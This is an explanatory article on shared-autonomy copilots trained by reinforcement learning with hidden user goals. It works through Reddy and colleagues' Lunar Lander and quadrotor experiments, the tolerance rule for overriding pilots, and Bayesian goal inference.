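# Shared autonomy with goals too complex to specify: copilots trained on simplified tasks and relaxed goals

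## What shared autonomy is and why some goals cannot be written down

In shared autonomy, a human and a software agent jointly control one system while it runs. The system may be a drone, a powered wheelchair, a surgical instrument, or a robot arm that feeds someone who cannot lift a fork. The human steers with a joystick, a keyboard or a more limited input device, and the agent adjusts, completes or replaces the human's command before it reaches the motors. *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (Reddy, 2018) traces the idea back to Ray Goertz's remote manipulator of 1949 and Ralph Mosher's Hardiman exoskeleton of 1969.

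A person and software share control because they are bad at different things. A person landing a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has to manage many motions at once in a craft whose physics feels unfamiliar. Software can learn to handle the motions, but it has no access to what the person wants from the landing. Giving the software too little autonomy leaves the user with a high workload, and giving it too much erodes the user's sense of control, according to the survey *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025).

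*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) uses the term more broadly, to include teams in which a person and a robot work side by side, for instance wrapping and stamping gift boxes. Sharing a single machine is more constrained, because two sets of commands have to produce one motion. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) calls the human in this arrangement the pilot and the agent the copilot. If a program stands in for the human, the program is the pilot.

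### Lunar Lander with the flags hidden

A small video game can illustrate most of the ideas. A lander starts at the top of the screen with a random push and falls towards the moon. A main engine slows the fall and two side thrusters steer. The standard version is in Gymnasium, a library of test environments for learning programs. Its documentation, *Lunar Lander*, lists four actions (do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine) and eight numbers describing the lander's state: horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, the tilt, how fast the tilt is changing, and whether each of the two legs touches the ground. The score rises as the lander nears the pad, slows down and levels out. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, and each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3. The episode ends with 100 points for a safe landing or minus 100 for a crash.

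In the standard game, the landing pad is always at the same coordinates, so a program can learn to fly there. Reddy and colleagues instead choose the pad's horizontal position at random at the start of each episode and leave it out of the eight numbers. The human pilot sees two flags on the screen that mark the pad, but the copilot receives only the eight numbers and the pilot's key presses.

The other rules are close to the original. Each of the six actions combines a steering command (left, right or off) with a main engine command (on or off). An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 steps a second, and ends early if the lander crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest. The researchers also made the lander's legs tougher for human players because the default game was too hard for them. People still tend to crash when they fly without help. A copilot can learn to land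 gently by itself, but it has no way of learning where to land.

### The goal as the hidden part of the state

The vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error against a numerical score. A *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment; in the game it is the eight numbers. An *action* $a$ is what the system does next. The *dynamics* $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$, and the *reward* is the score for a single step. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. The *action value* measures how good an action is in the long run:

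$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the policy $\pi$ picks every action after the first, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. So firing the main engine uses a little fuel now but can still have a high action value if it prevents a crash three seconds later.

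States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor define a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the copilot received the position of the flags, a Markov decision process would be enough to describe its task.

It doesn't, so the goal has to go somewhere else. The standard move is to make it part of the state. Write $g$ for the pilot's goal, here the horizontal position of the flags, and let the full state be the pair $(s,g)$. The copilot observes $s$ and never observes $g$. A decision process in which the agent observes only part of the state is a *partially observed* Markov decision process, or POMDP. In this one the hidden part has a simple structure, because $g$ stays fixed while $s$ moves:

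$$\tilde{T}\big((s',g)\mid (s,g),a\big)=T(s'\mid s,a)$$

The copilot receives the pilot's input $a^h$ instead of $g$. The pilot's policy $\pi_h$ assigns this input probability $\pi_h(a^h \mid s,g)$. Each key press is both a proposal for what the engines should do next and a clue about the goal, since a pilot headed for flags on the left will steer left more often than a pilot headed right.

Shervin Javdani and co-workers set out the POMDP formulation in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), and it is still in use. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also defines the state as the environment plus the hidden goal, for a copilot that helps people thread nuts and mesh gears with a robot arm.

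### What earlier methods took as known

Earlier methods solved the POMDP approximately by assuming that the dynamics, the set of possible goals, and the pilot's policy for each goal were known in advance. Reddy and colleagues object to all three assumptions.

Their complaint about dynamics is that fitting an accurate model of how a system behaves everywhere can be harder than learning to do the task. Contact is a clear example. The assembly parts in the experiments of Sha and colleagues have less than a millimetre of clearance, and what happens when a peg scrapes the rim of its hole depends on friction and on how the arm yields. Their copilot therefore learns by trial and error and never uses the equations of motion. But it practises in a simulator, and the researchers had to tune the simulator's friction, centre of mass and controller settings until it matched real movements. Someone still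 has to get the physics roughly right, though they don't have to build a model the copilot can plan with.

Javdani's 2015 formulation uses a discrete set of goals that includes the user's. This is reasonable for a table with three objects on it, but much less so for a kitchen. Fu, Xu and colleagues point out in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) that someone who has just picked up a sponge probably wants to clean a plate but might conceivably want to put it in the microwave.

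If the user's true goal is missing from the list, the user may be unable to reach it. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) works out a simple case in which a robot moves through open space, each goal is a point, and only the action chosen by the assistance reaches the motors. The result depends on the region enclosed by a string pulled tight around all the listed goals. If the robot is outside this region, the assistance moves it inwards whatever the user does. Once the robot is inside, the user can bring it to rest at any point there but can never get it out again. If the list holds just two landing sites, the region is the line segment between them, and a pilot who wants a third site off that segment cannot reach it. Real systems often mix in the user's raw command, which makes the restriction weaker, so I read this as the extreme case of the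 failure and not as a description of every product.

*Situational confidence assistance*, which Zurek and colleagues developed and *GUIDER* (2026) summarises, addresses goals that are missing from the robot's list. The robot monitors whether the known intents still explain the user's behaviour and returns control when they do not. This is safe enough, but it withdraws help just when the user attempts something unusual.

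Then there is the pilot's policy. A common model makes an input exponentially more likely the better it serves the goal:

$$p(a^h \mid s,g)\propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a^h)\big)$$

Here $Q_g$ is the action value for goal $g$. At $\beta=0$ the pilot acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the pilot approaches perfection. In between, the pilot's mistakes scatter around the right action, but real mistakes often lean in one direction. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had 12 people play Lunar Lander and found that they flew as if gravity were weaker than it is, and so kept hitting the ground. Slower physics explained their key presses better than the game's real physics did. When the researchers used the slower physics to infer where a player expected the lander to go next, then fired the engines that would take it there in the real game, the players landed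 more often and crashed less. A copilot that assumes random scatter cannot account for this bias, and may treat a misjudged fall as evidence about where the pilot wants to go.

People also change how they steer once they have help. Aronson and Short cite their own earlier finding that users probe an assistive system, work out how it behaves and alter their inputs to get what they want. Javdani and colleagues assume that the user acts without considering the assistance. This assumption makes the mathematics manageable but is hard to reconcile with that finding.

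The three kinds of knowledge are still worth using where they exist. In simulation, Reddy and colleagues got better results when they gave the copilot the goal list and a roughly correct model of the pilot.

### Four reasons a goal stays off the list

A goal can be missing from the list for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

It may simply be private. In a second experiment by Reddy and colleagues, four people flew a real quadrotor and had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four things: a red chair, a grey chair, some white styrofoam boards or a door. The copilot received the drone's position relative to the pad and no information about the target. Nothing about this goal is hard to write down, and a menu with four buttons would have settled it. The same is true of the flags in Lunar Lander, whose position is a single number. In both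 experiments the researchers withheld an easy goal on purpose, which also let them score the result. So the experiments test directly whether a copilot can help with a goal it doesn't have, and only by extension whether it can help with a goal nobody could describe. (The menu has its own cost, though. Javdani and colleagues point to earlier studies in which making users state their goals explicitly led to worse collaboration.)

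A goal can also lie on a continuum. Javdani and colleagues give the examples of where to put an object down and how large a bite to cut. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) addresses this problem for a robot arm that helps people eat. The user chooses a piece of food from a short list, so the robot can keep a probability for each piece. But how the user wants to cut, stab or scoop the tofu varies continuously. For that, the system uses demonstrations to learn a mapping that lets the joystick control the motion, instead of keeping probabilities. Dividing a continuum with three dimensions into just ten steps per dimension would already give a thousand goals.

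Goals that a person can judge easily but cannot describe are harder to handle. Suppose the quadrotor has to perch somewhere and act as a security camera. The pilot can tell at once from the picture whether the view is good enough. It is hard to turn that judgement into a rule about pixels, and the judgement may depend on how the pilot plans to use the footage. A list of possible goals doesn't help here, because nobody can write the entries. But the pilot can rate the result, for example by pressing a button at the end of the flight, and a training method can use that rating as reward.

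Finally, the goal may change during the task. Reddy gives the example of a drone pilot who follows a herd of animals and switches attention to individuals that unexpectedly look injured. Listing every animal as a possible goal would not solve this, because the POMDP above keeps $g$ fixed. Aronson and Short show that when a system adds up evidence about a fixed goal, its confidence grows without limit, so a user who switches goals must make an effort proportional to that already put into the first goal before the system registers the change. They suggest giving old evidence less weight over time. The robot can also cause the switch. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) models users who may adopt a new goal because the robot has started to move towards it.

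### Training on what the goals share

A designer who cannot write down the whole goal can still train the copilot on part of it. The *true goal* is what the pilot wants when the system is in use. Different pilots' true goals have a lot in common. Wherever the flags are, the lander must not tip over or come down too fast, and whichever object the camera should face, the quadrotor has to reach the pad. The designer can train the copilot on a *relaxed goal*, an objective that keeps what many goals share and drops or hides what is particular to one. The pilot supplies the missing part during use, through the ordinary control actions that fly the craft. For example, the pilot steers towards the flags while the copilot keeps the lander upright. This works only if the relaxed goal is useful and really is common to the pilots' true goals, and if the pilot's inputs convey the rest.

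Shared autonomy differs from other ways of learning from people, which generally need the human during training but afterwards let the program work alone. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program works out a reward function from a person's behaviour. In learning from demonstration, it learns a task from examples, and in some other methods a person rates or corrects it as it practises. Reddy and colleagues distinguish shared autonomy from these methods by what the agent can observe. If the agent can observe everything relevant to the task and only the reward is unclear, enough human feedback can in principle teach it to do the task alone. In their version of Lunar Lander, no amount of feedback can do this, because the flags are in a new place each episode and the copilot can infer their position only from the pilot's key presses.

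## Training the copilot with the goal hidden

The approach starts with the 2018 paper by Reddy and colleagues. Their copilot learns by trial and error and treats the pilot's key presses as one more sensor reading. In the main version, it has no list of goals. Later researchers have kept this arrangement but changed parts of it. Sha and colleagues, for instance, use a different learning algorithm.

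### Splitting the reward

Nobody can write the copilot's whole reward down in advance, because part of it depends on the pilot's private goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore split it in two:

$$R(s,a,s')=R_{\text{general}}(s,a,s')+R_{\text{feedback}}(s,a,s')$$

The *general reward* is a formula that the designer writes and the computer evaluates at every step. The *feedback reward* depends on what the pilot wants. The copilot has no formula for it and only receives its value, perhaps only once per attempt, when the pilot signals success or failure.

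In Lunar Lander, the general reward penalizes speed and tilt. The feedback reward is a large bonus for landing at the flags, or a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen. For the quadrotor, the general reward penalizes distance from the landing pad. The feedback reward is a large bonus for landing on the pad with the camera pointing at the right object, or a large penalty for crashing.

In both experiments, the crash penalty is part of the feedback reward. This is odd, because every pilot wants to avoid crashing, and the paper's introduction gives "not crashing" as an example of what the copilot learns from the known part of the reward. So the split separates what the computer can score at every step from what arrives at the end, which is not quite the same as separating what all pilots want from what one pilot wants.

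### Deleting the goal or hiding it

There are two ways to relax a goal that nobody can specify. One is to delete the goal term and train the copilot on the general reward alone:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{\text{general}}\right]$$

The other is to keep the goal term, draw a new goal $g$ for each practice episode, and hide it from the copilot:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(R_{\text{general}}+R_{\text{feedback}}^{\,g}\right)\right]$$

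The copilot's reward still depends on $g$, but its policy can depend only on the state and the pilot's input. It therefore learns which actions earn reward on average over the goals consistent with what it observes. Staying upright earns reward wherever the flags are, but flying left does so only if the flags are on the left, so the copilot has little reason to fly left without input from the pilot.

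Reddy and colleagues hide the goal from the copilot, while Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, train a copilot without a goal, only to satisfy constraints that hold for every goal.

Keeping the goal term in the reward gives the copilot a reason to learn to read the pilot's key presses, because it collects the bonus more often when it helps the pilot reach the flags. Without the goal term, the copilot earns nothing extra for that help. It could avoid a collision penalty by refusing to move, so Schaff and Walter need a separate rule to prevent this.

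One drawback of hiding the goal is that the copilot learns to favor the goals that were most common in practice. Suppose there are three landing sites, which are the goal in practice episodes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and landing at the right one earns 100 points. Always landing at the first, second or third site would then earn an average of 50, 30 or 20 points. A copilot practising alone learns to head for the first site, so a pilot who wants the third starts with a copilot biased against that choice. A copilot trained without the goal term would have no such preference. Sampling the goals evenly, as the game does with the flags, removes most of the problem, but someone has to know the range of goals well enough to sample from it.

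In Lunar Lander as Reddy and colleagues set it up, removing the whole feedback reward would also remove the crash penalty. The copilot would still be penalized for speed and tilt, but not directly for hitting the ground. Before deleting the goal term, a designer would have to move the crash penalty into the general reward.

### Pretraining with nobody at the controls

Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. In the simulated experiments, Reddy and colleagues trained their copilots for between 236 and 800 episodes. At up to 20 seconds an episode, a person sitting through the same training could spend about 1.3 to 4.4 hours at the keyboard, much of it with a copilot that still performs poorly.

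For the studies with people, the researchers therefore first trained the copilot in simulation to fly without a pilot, with a varying goal that it could not observe. Then they fine-tuned it on data from the person it would assist. The simulations gave some support for this approach. A copilot trained without a pilot helped one type of simulated pilot about as well as a copilot trained with that pilot.

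The quadrotor simulator was very crude. It treated the drone as a point mass with no external forces, noiseless velocity control and error-free sensors. At the start of each practice episode, the simulator drew a random target angle, which stood in for the object a future pilot would want to point the camera at, and hid it from the copilot. The angle would have served no purpose unless part of the reward depended on it, so the goal term must have been active even before a person was involved.

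A model this simple is enough to learn "fly towards the pad and come down", but it would be of little use for tasks that depend on contact and friction, such as Sha and colleagues' tasks with nuts and gears. In a plain-language article on Robohub, Reddy and colleagues call their method's need for training data a major weakness. They add that pretraining is not always an option, because it can be hard to build a faithful simulator or to design a general reward informative enough to teach something useful.

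Pretraining also can't teach the copilot what a particular person's key presses mean, because nobody presses keys during pretraining. The copilot has to learn this during fine-tuning, from feedback that may come once per episode. Schaff and Walter object that asking for feedback after every episode may be taxing or infeasible, and that the copilot needs more training for each new task.

Part of the same research group later designed a system to learn more from each piece of feedback. In *ASHA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) worked on robots that people control through noisy inputs, such as webcam images of their eyes. Their system first learns a compact set of useful robot behaviours offline, so the user's feedback only has to teach it which input calls for which behaviour. When an attempt succeeds, the system also uses that success to infer what the user meant during earlier failures,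 and learns from those failures.

### Learning between episodes

The copilot's input is the state and the pilot's current action, $\tilde{s}=(s,a^h)$. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each estimates the value of each action the copilot could take next.

Training uses *Q-learning*, which improves these estimates by comparing each one with what happened a moment later. Suppose the copilot took action $a$, received reward $r$ and ended up in situation $\tilde{s}'$. The target for the estimate is

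$$y=r+\gamma\,\hat{Q}\Big(\tilde{s}',\ \arg\max_{a'}Q(\tilde{s}',a')\Big)$$

The target $y$ is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Training reduces the squared difference between $y$ and $Q(\tilde{s},a)$. The current network $Q$ picks the best next action and an older copy of it, $\hat{Q}$, supplies the value, which helps keep the estimates from being too high. Because each target includes the value of the next action, a crash lowers the value of the last action before it, then of the action before that, until the copilot can detect trouble some seconds ahead.

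Standard deep Q-learning adjusts the network after every step. When a person is playing, those calculations can make the controls lag, which ruins the flying that the copilot is supposed to learn from. Reddy and colleagues therefore store each step in memory and adjust the network only after the episode ends, using random batches of stored steps.

They chose Q-learning partly because it is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn the value of the best action from experience in which a different action was taken. The copilot can therefore still learn from the pilot's own choices when those go through to the engines.

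The target $y$ assumes that the best action is taken at every later step, but in use the copilot lets the pilot take suboptimal actions. Its estimate of a risky action's value may therefore assume a perfect recovery that does not happen. The paper does not discuss this problem.

### The tolerance rule

Reddy and colleagues designed the copilot to change the pilot's command as little as possible, a principle they borrowed from earlier work on semi-autonomous driving and stabilisation. They decided against having it always take the action with the highest value, because people steer by watching what their inputs do. When pilots see no effect from their inputs, those inputs get worse, and the copilot has less information to work with.

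Their rule has three steps. First, subtract the lowest action value from all the others, so that the worst action is worth zero:

$$Q'(\tilde{s},a)=Q(\tilde{s},a)-\min_{a'}Q(\tilde{s},a')$$

Next, keep every action that is worth at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the best action $a^*$:

$$Q'(\tilde{s},a)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,Q'(\tilde{s},a^*)$$

Finally, the copilot executes whichever remaining action is closest to what the pilot pressed. In the experiments, closeness is the number of action components that match. Lunar Lander has two components, steering and main engine.

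The number $\alpha$ is the tolerance. The subtraction is needed because action values can be negative. Without it, if the best action were worth −10 and $\alpha$ were 0.5, the threshold would be −5, and even the best action would fall below it.

Take a made-up moment in Lunar Lander when the craft is falling too fast. After subtraction, suppose the six actions have these values:

| Action | Shifted value |
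|---|---|
| Right thruster command only | 0 |
| Nothing | 10 |
| Left thruster command only | 30 |
| Right command and main engine | 40 |
| Left command and main engine | 45 |
| Main engine only | 50 |

The pilot wants to go left and presses only the left key, which is worth 30. The result depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance $\alpha$ | Lowest value allowed | Actions that remain | What the lander does |
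|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | Main engine only |
| 0.2 | 40 | 40, 45, 50 | Left command and main engine |
| 0.6 | 20 | 30, 40, 45, 50 | Left command only |
| 1 | 0 | all six | Left command only |

At zero tolerance, the copilot flies the lander, and the pilot's key press matters only through its effect on the network's estimates. At 0.2, the pilot still goes left and the copilot adds the braking that the pilot forgot, which is the kind of help the method is meant to give. At 0.6, the pilot's action is good enough to go through unchanged. At 1, anything the pilot presses goes through, even the action worth 0.

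Counting matches is a crude measure of closeness. Suppose the pilot presses only the right key, an action worth 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.6. "Right command and main engine" matches the pilot's steering, and "left command only" matches the main engine being off. Each has one match, so the formula counts them as equally close, even though the left command turns the lander the opposite way. The formula has no rule for breaking the tie.

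The rule is also relative, because it depends on where an action's value falls between the worst and the best available at that moment. Multiplying all the values by the same number changes nothing. High above the moon, the six actions may hardly differ in value, but the copilot is exactly as strict there as it is just above the ground, so it can override the pilot over a difference that doesn't matter.

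Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) found something similar when they tested the rule in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*. With a simulated pilot that fires no engine above the landing zone, the copilot kept making unnecessary corrections there. They also object that $\alpha$ can't be interpreted directly and that the measure of closeness has to be redesigned for each task. Their alternative subtracts a penalty from the copilot's reward each time it overrides the pilot. In almost all their tests on Lunar Lander and *Super Mario Bros.*, this reached a given score with fewer overrides. But choosing the penalty requires a good understanding of the reward, and the version that adjusts the penalty automatically was only about as good as the 2018 rule. All the pilots were simulated, so it remains unknown whether people would be happier with fewer overrides.

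Another restriction is that the copilot has to compare every possible action. This is easy with six actions, but impossible with a joystick or throttle that can take any position. Schaff and Walter give this as a reason for building their copilot differently.

### Results with simulated pilots

Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with programs in place of people. The laggy pilot and the noisy pilot are handicapped versions of a program that learned the game knowing where the flags are. The laggy pilot has an 85% chance of repeating its last action at each step, so it chooses again only about every seven steps, or 0.13 seconds. The noisy pilot presses a random key 30% of the time. The sensor pilot just steers towards the flags, ignores gravity and never uses the main engine.

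| Pilot | Success alone | Crashes alone | Success with copilot | Crashes with copilot | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 0.150 | 0.750 | 0.287 | 0.186 | 0.8 |
| Noisy | 0.150 | 0.700 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| Sensor | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.060 | 0.650 | 0.2 |
| None (copilot alone) | – | – | 0.026 | 0.156 | 0 |

The program without a handicap succeeded in 72% of its episodes and crashed in 3%.

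With the copilot's help, the laggy pilot nearly doubled its success rate and crashed about a quarter as often. The pair also did far better than the copilot alone, which almost never landed at the flags, so the pilot must have been supplying the part of the goal hidden from the copilot.

However, the copilot reduced crashes much more than it increased successes. The laggy pilot's crash rate fell by 56 percentage points, while its success rate rose by only 14. The share of its episodes that ended in neither a success nor a crash rose from 10% to 53%. These would include safe landings in the wrong place and episodes that ran out of time. For the noisy pilot, that share rose from 15% to 60%. So the copilot was much better at the part of the goal that all pilots share than at getting a particular pilot to a particular place. Even with the copilot, the laggy pilot's success rate was far below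 the 72% that the same program achieved without the lag.

The best tolerance depended on the pilot. In separate runs, with a feedback reward adjusted to help the sensor pilot, the best value was 0 for that pilot and about 0.5 for the other two. This makes sense because the sensor pilot's key presses show where the lander should go, but following them would crash it.

### Twelve people playing Lunar Lander

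The main study had 12 participants, 11 men and one woman, with an average age of 24. Each played 20 practice episodes, then 30 alone and 30 with the copilot. The researchers varied the order of the two conditions so that practice would not favour either one.

The tolerance was 0.6, a value that was chosen by judgement to suit the game's difficulty and the average player. When the player pressed nothing, the tolerance dropped to 0 and the copilot took over completely. Because doing nothing is also a legitimate move, the player was given an extra key that meant "deliberately do nothing", which the copilot treated like any other command.

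With the copilot, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. A repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each person with themselves, gave $F(1,11)=165.0$ for success and $F(1,11)=260.0$ for crashes, both with $p<0.0001$. The paper plots the rates but doesn't give their numerical values, so the exact size of the effect is less clear than its direction. Players followed winding paths with sudden drops and late corrections when playing alone, but descended smoothly and gradually with the copilot.

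The teams also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often too, and both differences held for each of the 12 participants. There are at least two plausible reasons for the extra crashes. A tolerance of 0.6 lets through many actions that the copilot would not have chosen, and a series of slightly bad actions can add up to a crash even if each one passes the test. Flying to a particular spot also requires more tilting and sideways speed than landing anywhere. The study can't separate these two effects. Staying safe is easier for a copilot that isn't trying to reach the user's goal, so its low crash rate is hardly a reason to prefer it. But adding the human did increase crashes, which matters to a designer whose priority is avoiding them.

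The players' ratings fit the simulated results. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Reddy's doctoral thesis (2022), reports them on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Players gave the copilot an average of 6.17 for helping them avoid crashes, but only 4.83 for helping them land between the flags and 3.92 for helping them land quickly. The last two averages are not statistically distinguishable from the neutral 4. Some players found that the copilot steadied the craft too aggressively, which slowed the descent. Most still liked it, and "I prefer playing with the copilot" averaged 6.17.

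Every assisted player had a copilot that was both pretrained and fine-tuned, so the study does not show how much the fine-tuning added. It also measured only how well the players performed, not what they learned. They agreed almost unanimously that they played differently with the copilot (6.75), and a person who gets used to help may fly worse without it. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) examines this problem and uses the 2018 method as one of its baselines. Its own method is designed to help students learn. In Lunar Lander, simulated students trained with it were better at landing unaided than those trained with the 2018 method, and crashes stayed low during training.

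The paper soon reached readers interested in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, Shah (2018) summarised the method as adding the human's control input to the state and learning a policy from that. Shah also reported that the human-AI team did better than either alone in Lunar Lander, which is true of successes but not of crashes. Shah found the setting interesting because the human is still needed after training, unlike in typical reward learning. Reddy and colleagues draw the same distinction.

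### Four people flying a quadrotor

The quadrotor study flew a Parrot AR-Drone 2 indoors, with a motion-capture system tracking the drone and the landing pad. The four participants, whose average age was 23, each made two practice flights, then 20 flights alone and 20 with the copilot. Each flight lasted up to 30 seconds. The pilots chose among 18 actions, which combined six movements (four horizontal directions, descending and hovering) with turning left, turning right or not turning. An experimenter told them which object to point the camera at and pressed a button at the end to record whether they had done it.

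The pilots could look only through the drone's own camera, which made it easy to aim the camera but hard to find the pad. For the copilot, finding the pad was easy and aiming the camera was hard. People rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with the copilot, and they again had significantly more successes and fewer crashes with its help ($F(1,3)=44.1$ and $62.3$, both $p<0.01$). As in the game, the teams both succeeded and crashed more often than the copilot alone. The study had four participants, and Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal.

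The tolerance in this study was 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise. At a tolerance of 1, every action is allowed, so the closest allowed action to the pilot's is the pilot's own. The copilot therefore never overrode the pilots and flew the drone only when the pilot wasn't pressing a key. The pilots adapted by turning the drone towards the object first, then letting go of the keys so the copilot could fly to the pad. All four gave the copilot the top score for helping them land on the pad, but its average score for helping them point the camera was 2.25.

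This is a sensible way to share control of a drone, but it tests less of the method than Lunar Lander does. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, a later paper on inferring goals, describes the 2018 copilot as "implicitly inferring intent" and lists both tasks. But the copilot had little to infer with the quadrotor, because it was in control only when the pilot was pressing nothing, and its network had no memory of earlier key presses. Its only information about the goal was the direction in which the pilot had left the drone facing, and it only had to avoid changing that direction.

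The task could be split in two because the pilot could finish aiming before the flying began. In Lunar Lander, however, the same engines keep the craft upright and carry it to the flags, so a copilot has to work out where the pilot is going while both are steering.

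## How the human's actions reveal the goal

A pilot's key presses are usually ambiguous evidence about the goal. In Lunar Lander, a pilot may press left to travel left, to stop a drift to the right, or to level a tilting craft. A left press is therefore good evidence of where the flags are if the lander is level and still, but poor evidence if it is sliding to the right. Any method for inferring intent has to consider the input together with the state in which the pilot gave it.

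A network can learn what the human's input means without representing a goal. Alternatively, the designer can list the possible goals, and the copilot keeps a probability for each.

### Implicit decoding

Reddy and colleagues mostly rely on the network to infer the goal from the pilot's actions. The network receives the pilot's current action as one more input, and none of its parts represents a goal.

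Suppose the lander is high up and level in two practice episodes, and the pilot presses left in one and right in the other. Over many such episodes, flying left earns the landing bonus more often after a left press. Because the press is part of the input, the network can give "steer left" a high value in one case and a low value in the other. Ideally, its estimate would approach

$$Q(s,a^h,a)\approx\sum_g p(g\mid s,a^h)\,Q_g(s,a)$$

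Here $Q_g$ is the action value when the goal is $g$. The weight $p(g\mid s,a^h)$ is how often $g$ was the goal in practice when the pilot gave input $a^h$ in state $s$. The network never works out the terms of this sum. The averaging happens because the rewards come from episodes with different goals. (The match is only rough, since later rewards also depend on what the pilot presses later.)

The formula includes only the current press, so earlier presses matter only through their effect on the craft. Reddy and colleagues accept that inferring intent will in general require memory, and they suggest feeding in several past frames or using a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. On their own tasks, though, a network without memory worked better. One possible reason is that the current state already contains some information about earlier presses. For example,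 a lander that is far to the left and still moving left is probably there because the pilot steered it that way.

The sensor pilot is a good test of implicit decoding because it steers towards the flags but ignores gravity. Even with the copilot, it reached them in only 6% of its episodes. Its presses show the direction of the flags, so the copilot evidently had that information but made little use of it.

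In another experiment, the same pilot reached the flags in 46 of 100 episodes with a copilot trained alongside it, but in none with a copilot trained alongside the laggy pilot. The paper doesn't explain the gap between 6% and 46%. The researchers adjusted the feedback reward to help this pilot in at least one other test, so a different reward may be the reason. Not all of the 46% came from interpreting the pilot's presses, because the same copilot reached the flags in 18% of episodes with no pilot. Still, the contrast with the laggy pilot's copilot suggests that the network had learned what this particular pilot's presses meant. Implicit decoding needs no prior assumption about what "left" means, but the copilot has to learn the meaning from rewards earned with a suitable pilot.

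### A probability for each goal

A designer who can list the goals, and who has a model of how the pilot flies towards each one, can calculate the weights directly. Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability when evidence arrives:

$$p(g\mid s_{1:t},a^h_{1:t})\ \propto\ p(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi_h(a^h_i\mid s_i,g)$$

The copilot starts with a prior probability $p(g)$ for each goal and multiplies it by the probability of each input under that goal. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. These probabilities are the copilot's *belief*.

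Take two landing sites, one on the left and one on the right, that are equally likely at first. The pilot has two keys. A pilot heading for the left site presses left with probability 0.8, and a pilot heading for the right site does so with probability 0.3, perhaps to correct a drift. After one left press, the belief in the left site is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}\approx0.73$$

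A second left press raises the belief to 0.88, and a third raises it to 0.95. If the pilot then presses right, which has probability 0.2 under the more likely goal and 0.7 under the other, the belief falls to 0.84.

The probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 usually come from the exponential pilot model introduced earlier, known as the *noisily rational* model, and the designer has to choose its reliability $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ here would turn 0.8 into 0.94 and 0.3 into 0.16, and a single left press would then move the belief to 0.86. If the designer sets $\beta$ too high for the actual pilot, the copilot becomes confident too early.

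The multiplication also treats each press as independent of the previous one, but the laggy pilot repeats its last action 85% of the time. If the pilot in the example did this too, a second left press would have a probability of 0.97 under one goal and about 0.90 under the other, so it would barely help distinguish them. After three left presses, the correct belief would be about 0.76, whereas the multiplication gives 0.95.

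Javdani and colleagues point out another way to count evidence twice. Some earlier methods saved computation by using only the robot's starting and current positions to infer the goal. When assistance is on, the robot causes part of the movement between them. If it moves towards the cup because it predicts that the user wants the cup, and then treats that movement as evidence, its own action makes it more confident in the prediction. Their system therefore multiplies only the probabilities of the user's inputs. This removes one cause of lock-in on a wrong goal, though others remain.

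### Acting before the goal is certain

Many systems wait until one goal is likely enough, then help the user reach it. Javdani and colleagues call this *predict-then-act*. Its weakness is that the robot may not identify the goal until the user has almost reached it.

Their alternative, *hindsight optimisation*, acts on the whole belief $b(g)$. For each possible action, the copilot averages the action values over the goals and picks the action with the best average:

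$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(s,a)$$

(Javdani and colleagues write this with costs and minimise them, which comes to the same thing.) Suppose that the two landing sites give these values:

| Action | Value if left site | Value if right site | Average at belief 0.50 | Average at 0.73 | Average at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Brake and go straight down | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
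| Steer right | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

When the two sites are equally likely, and even after one left press, the copilot's best choice is to brake, which helps the pilot reach either site. After three left presses, the copilot steers left. The averaging favors braking without anyone having to specify that it serves both goals. Training on a relaxed goal also relies on what the goals share, but the designer has to identify it in advance.

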